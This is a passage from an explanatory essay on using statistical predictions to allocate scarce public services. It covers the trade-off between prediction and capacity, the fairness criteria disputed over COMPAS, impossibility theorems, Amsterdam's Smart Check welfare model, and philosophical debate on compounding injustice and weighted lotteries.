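benefit = ½ × (1 ÷ w² − 1 ÷ (w + b)²)

where w is the household's consumption before the payment and b is the payment. By this formula, $100 does about seven times as much good for a household living on $500 a year as for one living on $1,000. Telling the poorest households from the merely poor therefore becomes very valuable, and the programme should spend more on surveys and less on payments. Much of a small budget should go to surveys first.

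Choosing either definition is a value judgment. Under the first, a household just below the poverty line is as urgent as a destitute one, and helping a household just above the line counts for nothing. An agency cannot work out whether it needs better predictions until it has decided how much more the worst-off matter.

The programme could also change the size of its payments. Under the second definition, the researchers found that the typical programme would do better by giving larger payments to fewer households. With much larger budgets, smaller payments to more households did more good.

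### Helping whole schools or individual pupils

An agency can also save the cost of individual predictions by sending help to schools or districts and letting local staff distribute it. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They gave individual targeting a large advantage by assuming that the predictions an agency pays for are perfect.

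In a simple version of their model, help raises each person's welfare by a fixed amount, except that people who are already well off gain less. Choosing whole schools, and helping everyone in them, is at least as good as choosing individuals if

p ÷ B ≥ ρ × (1 − g × (1 − B ÷ C))

Here p is the cost of prediction, B is the total budget, C is the cost of helping everybody, and ρ is the average share of pupils who are well off. The parameter g measures how much this share varies between schools, from 0 (no variation) to 1 (the most the model allows).

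Suppose 40% of pupils are well off and the budget could help a tenth of all pupils. If the well-off share ranges from 8% in the poorest school to 72% in the richest, g is 0.8, and choosing schools is at least as good as predicting for individual pupils when prediction would use more than about 11% of the budget. If the share ranges only from 32% to 48%, g is 0.2 and the threshold rises to about 33%. A pupil's school is a good substitute for individual information only when the well-off share differs a lot between schools.

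Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with family incomes in American school districts. They assumed that prediction would cost a fifth of the budget, the budget could cover half the districts, and staff in each district could avoid helping the best-off 30% of its pupils. Choosing districts did more good in the Los Angeles area and New York, where inequality between the selected districts was high, and choosing individuals did more good in Utah.

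These results depend largely on the assumed cost of prediction, which is realistic when an agency has to collect new data. In Ethiopia, surveying 100 households costs $1,300, more than twice the $500 that a programme with 5% capacity would then give out. But a state that already holds every pupil's test scores can make predictions for much less. A struggling pupil in a prosperous school also gets nothing, and relying on staff to avoid the best-off pupils means that teachers still do part of the individual selection a model would have done.

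The evidence from programmes is mixed. Wisconsin probably didn't need individual scores, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a study of outreach to prevent evictions in which targeting individuals worked substantially better than targeting neighbourhoods.

Jacobsen and Kohli found that strict privacy protection makes little difference to whether it is better to target areas or individuals. Privacy is a possible reason to target areas, because if a programme helps only poor people, anyone who learns that a neighbour is enrolled also learns that the neighbour is poor. The paper compares the two approaches under differential privacy, a mathematical rule that limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. In its version, each person learns only whether they will get help, and changing one person's data has little effect on what everyone else learns. In a large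 population with a budget to match, the loss from protecting privacy becomes negligible for both approaches, so the choice still depends on inequality and the cost of data. This may not hold for a small programme, because the privacy rule works by adding random noise, which matters more when there are fewer people.

### The cost of waiting for better data

Agencies can often improve predictions by waiting, since a school knows more about a pupil after two years than after one. But people may come to harm in the meantime. Suppose ten pupils each have a 50% chance of dropping out within a year. The school might identify six of them now with a rough score, but only about five a year later with a perfect one, because the others would have dropped out.

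*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that waiting can also make the ranking worse. In its model, each person has their own fixed chance of dropping out in each period, and the agency gets a new signal, such as an exam result, about everyone who remains. Its estimate for each person improves over time, but the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to identify, tend to leave first. Those who remain are more alike, so the agency may put more pairs of them in the wrong order than it did at the start. This is most likely when risks vary widely.

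The researchers conclude that the agency should rarely wait much beyond the halfway point if it has to hand out all its help at once and the help always works. This conclusion applies only when there are many periods, because their formula sets the latest sensible time at half the total number of periods plus an allowance that grows as the budget shrinks. When the budget covers a tenth of the people, the allowance is more than eight periods even under the most favourable assumptions, so the formula doesn't rule out any waiting time unless there are at least 17 periods. It therefore gives no guidance to a school that reviews its pupils once a year for four years.

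Their simulations are more useful for short programmes. They used dropout rates from a long-running American study of pupils to calculate the best way to spread help over time. It was better to act earlier when budgets were larger or differences in risk were greater. The simulations assume that each pupil's risk stays the same until the pupil gets help. If risks change unpredictably, recent information is more valuable and the case for keeping some places for later is stronger.

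### When the number of places is fixed

The strongest reason to invest in prediction is that an agency often cannot add places. A transplant service cannot order more livers, and a school that has hired its counsellors for the year must choose which pupils they see. When capacity is fixed, the prediction-access ratio does not matter, and any affordable improvement in choosing who gets the places is worthwhile.

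Once an agency has linked its records and built a model, scoring another thousand people costs very little, while every extra place costs as much as the last. In Los Angeles, adding 70 places to the existing 700 would cost about $840,000 a year. About 24.5% of people on the county's list become homeless, so those places would reach about 17 more people who would otherwise lose their homes. A model that raised that share to 27% would reach just as many with the existing places. It would be better value if it cost less than $840,000 a year and the help worked equally well for the people selected.

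Costs can outweigh even a high ratio. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues repeated their 2025 calculations assuming that a step in capacity cost four times as much as an equal step in prediction. Better prediction was then the better choice in many more situations, but an agency that could screen only a few people still did better by expanding. They did not account for the difference between one-off and recurring costs, which could favour either option. An agency may pay for most of a model once and use it for years, but it must keep checking and updating it.

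Whether capacity is fixed depends on who is deciding. A caseworker with 20 places can only choose who gets them, but the legislature that paid for 20 could pay for 30. Better prediction is not a reason for the legislature to stop considering adding places.

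## Which fairness criteria can an allocation satisfy?

An agency must also consider how places and prediction errors are divided between groups, such as men and women or Black and white people. Researchers have proposed several statistical tests of whether a model treats groups fairly. A model can rarely pass all of them, although each sounds reasonable, and forcing it to pass one can hurt the group the test was meant to protect.

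### Five criteria and the complaints behind them

Two of the tests use error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it doesn't flag, which is 100% minus recall.

| Criterion | What must be the same in each group | Who can complain if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal calibration | The share of people with a given score who have the outcome | People whose scores overstate their group's risk |
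| Equal precision | The share of flagged people who have the outcome | Flagged people in the group whose flags are more often wrong |
| Equal false positive rates | The share of people without the outcome who get flagged | People who would have done nothing wrong but face a burden |
| Equal false negative rates | The share of people with the outcome who go unflagged | People who will come to harm but get no help |
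| Equal selection rates | The share of the whole group who get flagged | Members of the group that gets less of a good or more of a burden |

COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, shows why calibration matters. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who reads the rating the same way for both will overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but Broward County, Florida, where the data came from, did not use it.

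Calibration and precision are easy to confuse. Suppose a tool is calibrated, so that a given score means the same risk for men and women, and it flags everyone with a risk above 50%. If the average risk is 80% among flagged men and 55% among flagged women, the flags will be right more often for men, so the tool's precision will differ by sex.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that equal selection rates may be desirable, or even legally required, in hiring and admissions, but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If two groups differ in risk, a court could equalise detention rates only by detaining lower-risk people from one group or releasing higher-risk people from the other.

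### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters had used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
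|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low-risk.

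Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally likely to be right for both races, and the table supports this. Other researchers found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race. ProPublica accepted that precision was similar but said the wrong predictions still affected the two groups very differently. Both sides' figures were broadly right, but they were using different criteria.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data set raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also made COMPAS's precision look better than it was. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

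Both sides also used re-arrest as a stand-in for crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, COMPAS could be well calibrated for re-arrest and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit.

Unequal false positive rates matter because of what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a flag a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average gap in penalties between the groups is then

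gap in penalties = extra penalty for a flag × gap in false positive rates

If a flag added 100 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would spend about 21 more days in jail on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. The same gap would favour Black defendants if a flag instead brought a place on a support programme.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision for each group cannot also have equal error rates. The proof uses only the four counts behind the table. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate (recall), FPR its false positive rate and PPV its precision.

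As shares of the whole group, the correct flags are p × TPR and the wrong flags are (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones at (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people.

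| Base rate | People who will reoffend | Correct flags | Wrong flags | People who won't reoffend | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 233 | 500 | 47% |
| 30% | 300 | 210 | 140 | 700 | 20% |

The group with the higher base rate has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags. If precision is the same in both groups, it must also get more wrong flags. Because this group has fewer people who do not reoffend, a larger share of them is wrongly flagged.

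A better tool could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% without catching fewer reoffenders, but its precision for that group would have to rise to 78%. If precision for the second group stayed at 60%, flags in that group would be wrong nearly twice as often as in the first (40% versus 22%), giving its members a new reason to complain.

The identity explains only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had caught the same share of white reoffenders as Black ones (72%), with its precision for white defendants unchanged, the white false positive rate would have been about 32%. It was 23% because COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. Equal precision rules out equal error rates, but it leaves some choice about which errors differ and by how much.

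Moving the cut-off does not remove the conflict, and neither does replacing flags with scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

1. Scores are well calibrated within each group.
2. People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
3. People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

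They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

If x is below 1, dividing gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Because x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. If x equals 1, y must be 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

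Neither exception, perfect prediction or equal base rates, helps much. No tool for predicting people's lives is close to perfect, and when base rates are equal, a useless model that gives everyone the same score meets all three conditions. A tool can come close to meeting the conditions only if the data are close to one of the exceptions. The theorem also applies to any way of assigning risks, so a court can't avoid it by going back to judges' own estimates.

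One response is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ. The theorem still applies, so a score that equalizes error rates across groups with different base rates gives up full calibration, and a deployer could no longer take a 30% score to mean a 30% risk in every group.

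### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The conflict is less troubling if some of the criteria have little to do with fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the criteria are not necessary for fairness, using an example about people who hold coins. Here is a version with numbers.

Each person holds a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. In room A, 50 people have coins with an 80% chance and 50 have coins with a 20% chance. In room B, 20 people have the 80% coins and 80 have the 20% coins. Someone who can read the labels predicts heads for every 80% coin and tails for every 20% coin.

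On average, the false positive rate will be 20% in room A and 6% in room B, and the false negative rate will be 20% in room A and 50% in room B. Selection rates will also differ. Precision would differ too if the better coins in room B had a 60% chance instead of 80%. Yet no one seems to have been treated unfairly, since each prediction depends only on the coin's exact chance, not on the room. Of the criteria in the first table, only calibration holds no matter how the coins are divided, so Hedden concludes that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

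*Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's rate can fall without anyone in the group being better off. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Suppose the police had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed little risk, and COMPAS had correctly rated them all as low-risk. The false positive rate would have dropped from 45% to 29%, but the same 805 people would have been wrongly flagged and 1,000 more would have been arrested.

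Critics reply that people are not like coins, because a real risk score is an average over people whose records look alike, and one person's true chance may be far from that average. If an agency has poor records for one group, its model will more often overlook facts that count in those people's favour, and unequal error rates may result from this. A response to Hedden published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute concludes that his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that the other criteria, though not necessary in every system, might be necessary in some of the most widely used ones.

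Calibration is also a very weak safeguard on its own, because a model can pass by giving everyone the average risk. A lender could ignore residents' individual finances, assign everyone in a district the district's average risk of default, and turn away every safe borrower there. Hedden's argument is about which criteria are necessary for fairness, so it does not imply that a calibrated model is fair.

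The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks error rates are relevant to fairness. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group. It therefore concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. For this reason, she compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In Broward County, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants.

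This ratio resembles the trade-off in the threshold rule, where a deployer decides how many needless detentions it would accept to avoid a missed case. If the deployer would accept more of them for one group than for another, that group has a strong complaint. But the ratio can differ even when the deployer applies one threshold to everyone, as in the coin example, where it is 1 in room A and 0.25 in room B. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios do not in themselves make a tool unfair, but treats them as a reason to suspect that something is unfair. On that view, an agency that finds such a gap should check whether it has worse data for one group, whether its target variable is biased, and whether a more accurate model would shrink the gap.

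### Fair predictions and fair distributions

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argues that unfair prediction and unfair allocation are separate problems. A prediction can contain systematic errors about a group, and a decision can distribute goods unjustly even if every prediction is right. Much of the debate about fairness criteria instead assumes that a single criterion can settle whether a decision is fair.

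One of Beigang's examples is an employer that prefers applicants whose parents have worked for the company, because it correctly believes that they settle in faster and are more productive. But few non-Christian applicants have a parent who worked there, often because their families immigrated recently, so equally talented people get unequal chances. A more accurate prediction of productivity would not help, because the objection is to giving out jobs on that basis. In another example, the outcome is fine even though the employer's belief is biased. The employer wrongly believes that women can't work hard, but hires a woman anyway because her qualifications are so much better.

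Beigang would test a distribution by assuming that the predictions are perfect, then asking which characteristics should affect who gets the good. This would have revealed the problem with the software that allocated health care by predicted spending, since even perfect predictions would have favoured people with better access to care. The distinction does not settle the COMPAS dispute, however, because Beigang leaves open which statistical test shows that a prediction is unbiased.

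Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, study what happens to inequality after an agency starts using a model. They simulated different ways of using predictions to assign people to six employment programmes, using records of about 100,000 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. In those records, 43.6% of women became long-term unemployed, compared with 39.7% of men.

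Forcing the risk predictions to satisfy equal selection rates or equal recall made the programmes less effective both at reducing long-term unemployment overall and at closing the gap between women and men. Women had the higher average risk, so giving both sexes equal priority moves places away from the group the policy is meant to help.

The result comes from a simulation with old data, and the researchers do not say that fairness constraints always backfire. They advise forecasting how a constraint would change people's lives before imposing it. In the simulation, predicting how each person would fare under each programme led to a better and more equal distribution than predicting risk.

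That approach can also resolve some political disputes. Austria's employment service proposed concentrating support on jobseekers with middling prospects, arguing that expensive programmes would do little for the rest. The Swiss simulation found this no more efficient than helping those at highest risk. Zezulka and Genin explain in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. People who wanted efficiency and people who wanted to help the worst-off could therefore have supported the same policy, but a risk score would not have revealed this.

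Testing fairness only before deployment also misses the effects of the decisions a model informs. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof that a model satisfying calibration or equal error rates on its training data will violate them once its predictions change decisions and therefore outcomes. For example, if training places help flagged women more than flagged men, a smaller share of the flagged women will end up unemployed, so the model's precision will differ between the sexes.

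### Does scarcity turn accuracy into inequality?

Most fairness tests don't account for the number of places available. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that when places are scarce, a more accurate ranking makes groups' chances of getting a place more unequal.

In their model, risk follows a bell curve in each of two groups. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, but group A's average risk is higher by Δ. The model sees a noisy version of each person's risk, and ρ, the correlation between score and risk within a group, measures its accuracy. People whose scores exceed a cut-off t get the good or the burden. If D is group A's selection rate divided by group B's, then for high cut-offs

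D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

The three quantities multiply, so greater accuracy raises the ratio more when the cut-off is higher. With the averages that Moon and colleagues use in their simulation (0.8 and 0.3) and places for 5% of people, raising ρ from 0.4 to 1 raises the ratio from about 1.5 to 2.9. Noise in the scores partly hides the difference between the groups, and they describe this noise as an accidental buffer against inequality.

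They tested the idea on two real data sets. One contained 37,201 case notes on 583 families involved with a child welfare agency in Toronto. They used a language model to classify each note by whether it recorded progress towards the family's goals, and measured a family's risk as the share of its notes that recorded none. Risk averaged 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for families in the outer city.

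The cancer test used a model trained on American records to predict who would die of breast cancer within five years. The model did not use race, but its average predicted risk was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for white patients. The table shows how many times more likely the higher-risk group was to be selected.

| Share of people selected | Simulation | Toronto families (inner ÷ outer city) | Cancer patients (Black ÷ white) |
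|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The ratio rose with scarcity in all three cases. But the Toronto result for the scarcest places is based on about 29 families, about 16 of them from the inner city. If three of those 16 places had gone to outer-city families, the ratio would have been about 1.8. The researchers also varied accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores, which nearly always brings groups' selection rates closer together. This does not show what happens when an agency replaces a poor model with a better one, because the better model may use different information and make different errors about each group.

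The effect is slower than the word "exponential" suggests, because the cut-off rises slowly as places become scarcer. In the simulated population, cutting places from 5% of people to 0.5% would raise the ratio from 2.9 to about 4.4, but shrink the absolute gap in selection rates from about five percentage points to less than one. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio because it shows how chances are divided when everyone's chance is small. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, likewise find that under strict ranking the ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink, and that ratios and absolute gaps can give different impressions of the same policy.

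An unequal ratio may not be a bad thing if it follows a real difference in need. In the cancer data, about 10.7% of the Black patients died of breast cancer within five years, compared with 5.5% of the white patients. At 5% capacity, the model also selected Black patients about twice as often as white patients. If selection meant faster treatment, that gap would match the difference in need. A lottery for the same places would equalise selection rates, but it would do so by cutting the number of Black patients selected from about 1,480 to about 840, which would take places away from the worse-off group.

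Moon and colleagues acknowledge that whether the disparity hurts a group depends on what the agency is allocating and which group ranks higher. Their result is most worrying when selection imposes a burden, or when the measured gap does not reflect real need, as with the health-spending software.

Agencies can use the model even if they don't accept that accuracy is a trap. Moon and colleagues recommend reporting how the ratio would change if the budget fell or the scores became more precise. They also suggest giving everyone above a certain score equal priority and drawing lots among them. The lottery makes sense when the differences between those scores are mostly noise, but if the differences are real, it leaves some of the people in most danger to chance.

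### The price of equal recall

Scarcity also changes how much a fairness rule reduces the number of people with the outcome who get a place. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) measure this reduction by comparing allocations with and without the rule. They study cases where a model has much more information about one group than another, perhaps because one group has longer medical records.

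Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, and a clinic has 100 appointments. A model correctly identifies every sick person in group 1 but assigns everyone in group 2 the same 10% risk.

| Rule | Appointments for group 1 | Appointments for group 2 | Sick people seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| See as many sick people as possible | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 55 |
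| Equal recall | 9 | 91 | 18 |

Equal recall requires the clinic to see the same share of each group's sick people. Since it takes ten appointments to find one sick person in group 2, that group gets nearly all the appointments, and the clinic sees fewer than a fifth as many sick people as it could without the requirement. If each group had half as many sick people and the clinic had half as many appointments, it would see fewer than a tenth as many as it could. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that equal recall can reduce the number of sick people seen by an arbitrarily large factor.

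Two proposed alternatives limit how much fairness can reduce the number of sick people seen. One adapts proportional fairness, a rule from economics that gives more weight to helping a group when that group is getting little. The other compares the number of sick people seen in each group with the number who could be seen if that group had every appointment. In this example, both rules give each group 50 appointments. With two groups of equal size and an accurate model, neither rule can cut the number of sick people seen by more than half.

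Up to half the benefit is still a lot to lose, and the theory can't show whether fairness justifies that loss because it counts only successful placements. Giving group 2 no appointments is hard to defend, since its members are just as likely to be sick and lose out because the clinic knows less about them. It may be better to improve the information, for example by giving group 2 a cheap screening test. That would reduce the conflict between the groups, whereas a fairness rule only determines how they share the resulting losses.

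### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build fairness into a welfare model from the start. The model, called Smart Check, assessed applications for benefits and flagged those that seemed to need a caseworker to investigate them for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in a joint investigation in 2025.

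The city took many of the precautions experts recommend. It chose a model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Officials tested the model for bias, sought outside reviews and consulted a council representing benefit recipients, which opposed the project.

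The first version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it left out nationality, because other facts in the records can be correlated with nationality. The city responded by reweighting the training data, or changing how much each past case counts when the model learns. In tests on past cases, this largely removed the difference.

The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The trial also didn't show that the model was better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned Smart Check late that year for both reasons.

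A likely reason for the reversal is that Smart Check's training data came from people the city had already investigated, who were not a representative sample of new applicants. Reweighting can equalise error rates in the old cases without equalising them in new ones. Chance can also create or hide a gap in a short pilot. If a model's true false positive rate is 30% in each of two groups, and the pilot includes 100 honest applicants from each, the measured rates will often differ by six points and occasionally by 13 or more.

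After the project ended, caseworkers again chose whom to investigate. Their choices can also produce unequal error rates, which are harder to measure because caseworkers do not score every applicant.

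## Is it fair to refuse someone because of a statistical prediction?

Suppose Amsterdam's model had found errors and fraud better than caseworkers did and had wrongly flagged the same share of honest people in every group. An honest applicant it flagged could still object that the city was investigating her because of what other people had done. Neither greater accuracy nor equal error rates would answer that objection.

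### The claim to be judged as an individual

The applicant's argument runs as follows:

1. A decision about a person should depend on facts about that person.
2. A risk score depends on what happened to other people with similar records.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to refuse or burden someone because of a risk score.

The best reply is that everyone who predicts how a person will do generalises from other people. A counsellor who meets a pupil and expects her to fail is relying on pupils he has known. A score does use facts about the person, such as missed classes, but it uses other people's histories to work out what those facts mean, as the counsellor must.

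Fairness can require ignoring differences between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, citing Frederick Schauer. Some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, yet scanning everyone's bags seems fair, while extra checks for high-risk passengers may not.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that generalising is always unfair, but a narrower complaint is still justified when the records lack detail. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) points out that in one widely used census dataset, 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both some high earners and some low earners. Someone with a lot at stake can reasonably ask the deployer to consider relevant facts that it could easily find out. For example,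 a court considering jail owes the defendant a hearing.

### Circumstances nobody chose

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes a young man called Brett, whose father and older brother are both in prison. Brett commits a crime at 18, goes to prison and later applies for parole. Suppose the data show that people with relatives in prison reoffend more often. Brett could argue:

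1. It is unfair to make people worse off because of something they could not control.
2. Brett could not control what his father and brother did.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to refuse him parole because of them.

The first premise is too broad. Nobody chooses to have poor eyesight, but an airline may refuse to hire a pilot who can't see well. A transplant service that puts the sickest patients first makes less sick patients wait because of their health, which they didn't choose either. If officials had to ignore every unchosen fact about a person, they could not allocate anything by need.

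Brett's case still seems troubling, partly because of what the state does with the prediction. Mayson (2018) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that officials in the criminal system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible. Few people would object if Brett's family history got him a mentor on release. But support may not be enough to make a dangerous person safe, and future victims would not have chosen the risk either, so the argument doesn't rule out detention altogether. But if Brett were detained, he would lose his freedom for other people's safety partly because of the family he was born into, which is a reason to demand strong evidence and to try support first.

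### Acting on the effects of past injustice

Hellman's own argument is limited to injustice, about which she is more confident. She leaves open whether it is also wrong to add to someone's misfortune. In her account, a decision-maker compounds an injustice when it treats the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason to act and thereby makes the harm worse.

Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more for life insurance. The abuse then costs her money as well. Another example is Aliyah, who lacks skills that employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. An employer that turns her down for this reason adds to the harm that the underfunding did.

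The argument is:

1. There is a moral reason not to compound injustice.
2. Accurate predictions often rely on the effects of injustice.
3. Therefore, there is a moral reason not to refuse people because of such predictions, although other reasons can outweigh it.

More data may not help. In a third example, employers discriminate against a Black man called Darnell, so he earns less than he should. A lender that knows about such discrimination stops using income to predict repayment and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have damaged all of these too.

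Hellman accepts that her principle may make a difference only for people just below the cut-off. She thinks it is strong enough to decide Amy's case. But an insurer that spread the cost over all its customers might lose them to cheaper rivals, so a law may have to require every insurer to do the same. The software that chose patients by predicted spending also seems to fit her definition. To the extent that prejudice had reduced spending on Black patients' care, the software used an effect of that prejudice as a basis for giving them less.

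Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be objectionable but denies that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks other concerns explain why Hellman's examples seem objectionable. One is that we should avoid making things worse for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, whether because of abuse or illness. Another is that an insurer that profits from knowing about abuse may seem to treat the abuse as acceptable.

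To remove the second concern, Eidelson imagines a prison system that uses a personality test to decide who gets early release. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state isn't exploiting the abuse. Eidelson concludes that the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues that the duty not to compound injustice is appealing partly because of a different duty.

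Eidelson worries mainly about how these decisions affect society. When inequality follows lines such as race, people start to treat race as a sign of ability, and those who expect rejection have less reason to train. Giving opportunities to the people with the best prospects sustains this pattern, even if every prediction is right. Imperfect prediction makes the problem worse, because disadvantaged people who would do well tend to look less like typical high performers, so a model is more likely to miss them.

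On Hellman's account, a lender should consider why an applicant has a low score. The lender will rarely know this, but she thinks a well-supported belief is enough to give it a reason. On Eidelson's account, the lender should consider how its lending affects the gap between groups. If looser criteria would lead many poorer borrowers to default and lose their homes, strict criteria may be better on his account. Eidelson's account is easier to turn into policy, but it explains less well why Aliyah herself has a complaint. An employer could narrow the gap by hiring other people from her neighbourhood, and she would still be out of work because of her school.

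### When every employer uses the same model

A hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being silly. But Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that she does not wrong the people she turns away unless they have some other right to a reasoned decision. They think it is a different matter when thousands of employers adopt the same arbitrary rule:

1. It is wrong to shut someone out of a wide range of important opportunities without a good justification.
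2. If most employers in a field use one model, anyone it misjudges will be turned down by most of them.
3. A model's mistake does not justify this.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to let one imperfect model decide across a whole field.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified people who apply. If their mistakes are independent, the share of qualified people whom all five reject is

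0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, the share is 20%, or 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer is exactly as accurate as before. The model could also satisfy a fairness criterion, because the 2,000 might be spread evenly across groups.

Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use HireVue's hiring tools. Companies that customise a shared model may still make correlated decisions, though they will not all reject the same people.

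One reply is that managers share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent either. Some people are also unsuitable for a whole field, and employers are right to all reject them. Most people can take only one full-time job, so once the top-ranked applicants have accepted offers, employers have to consider others. The worry is therefore greatest when a model rejects everyone below a fixed score, or when the same people can collect many opportunities, such as interviews.

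It is also hard to blame anyone in particular for the problem. If one employer's arbitrary rule wrongs nobody, an employer can say it did nothing wrong by buying the same software as its rivals. Creel and Hellman want to make decisions less uniform, partly by adding some randomness.

### What does fairness require when claims are equal?

In 1990 the philosopher John Broome gave a separate reason for randomness, which Jain and colleagues apply to machine learning. On his theory, a person has a claim to a good if fairness is the reason they should get it, and the claim may rest on need, merit or desert. Fairness, he argues, requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

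A right settles what must happen, whatever other people are owed. A claim is weaker, but it remains even when someone else would benefit more. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one leaves the other's claim unmet. But the hospital can give each patient a chance of getting it, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

Now suppose one claim is slightly stronger. If equal claims entitle both patients to a 50% chance, it would be strange for a tiny difference to leave one of them with no chance at all. Broome therefore proposes a weighted lottery:

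chance of getting the good = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all claims

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that it would be very unfair for a claim to win over a far stronger one. Jain and colleagues illustrate his point with two patients whose chances of surviving a transplant are 99% and 1%. The table compares three pairs of patients, treating each patient's chance of survival as the strength of their claim.

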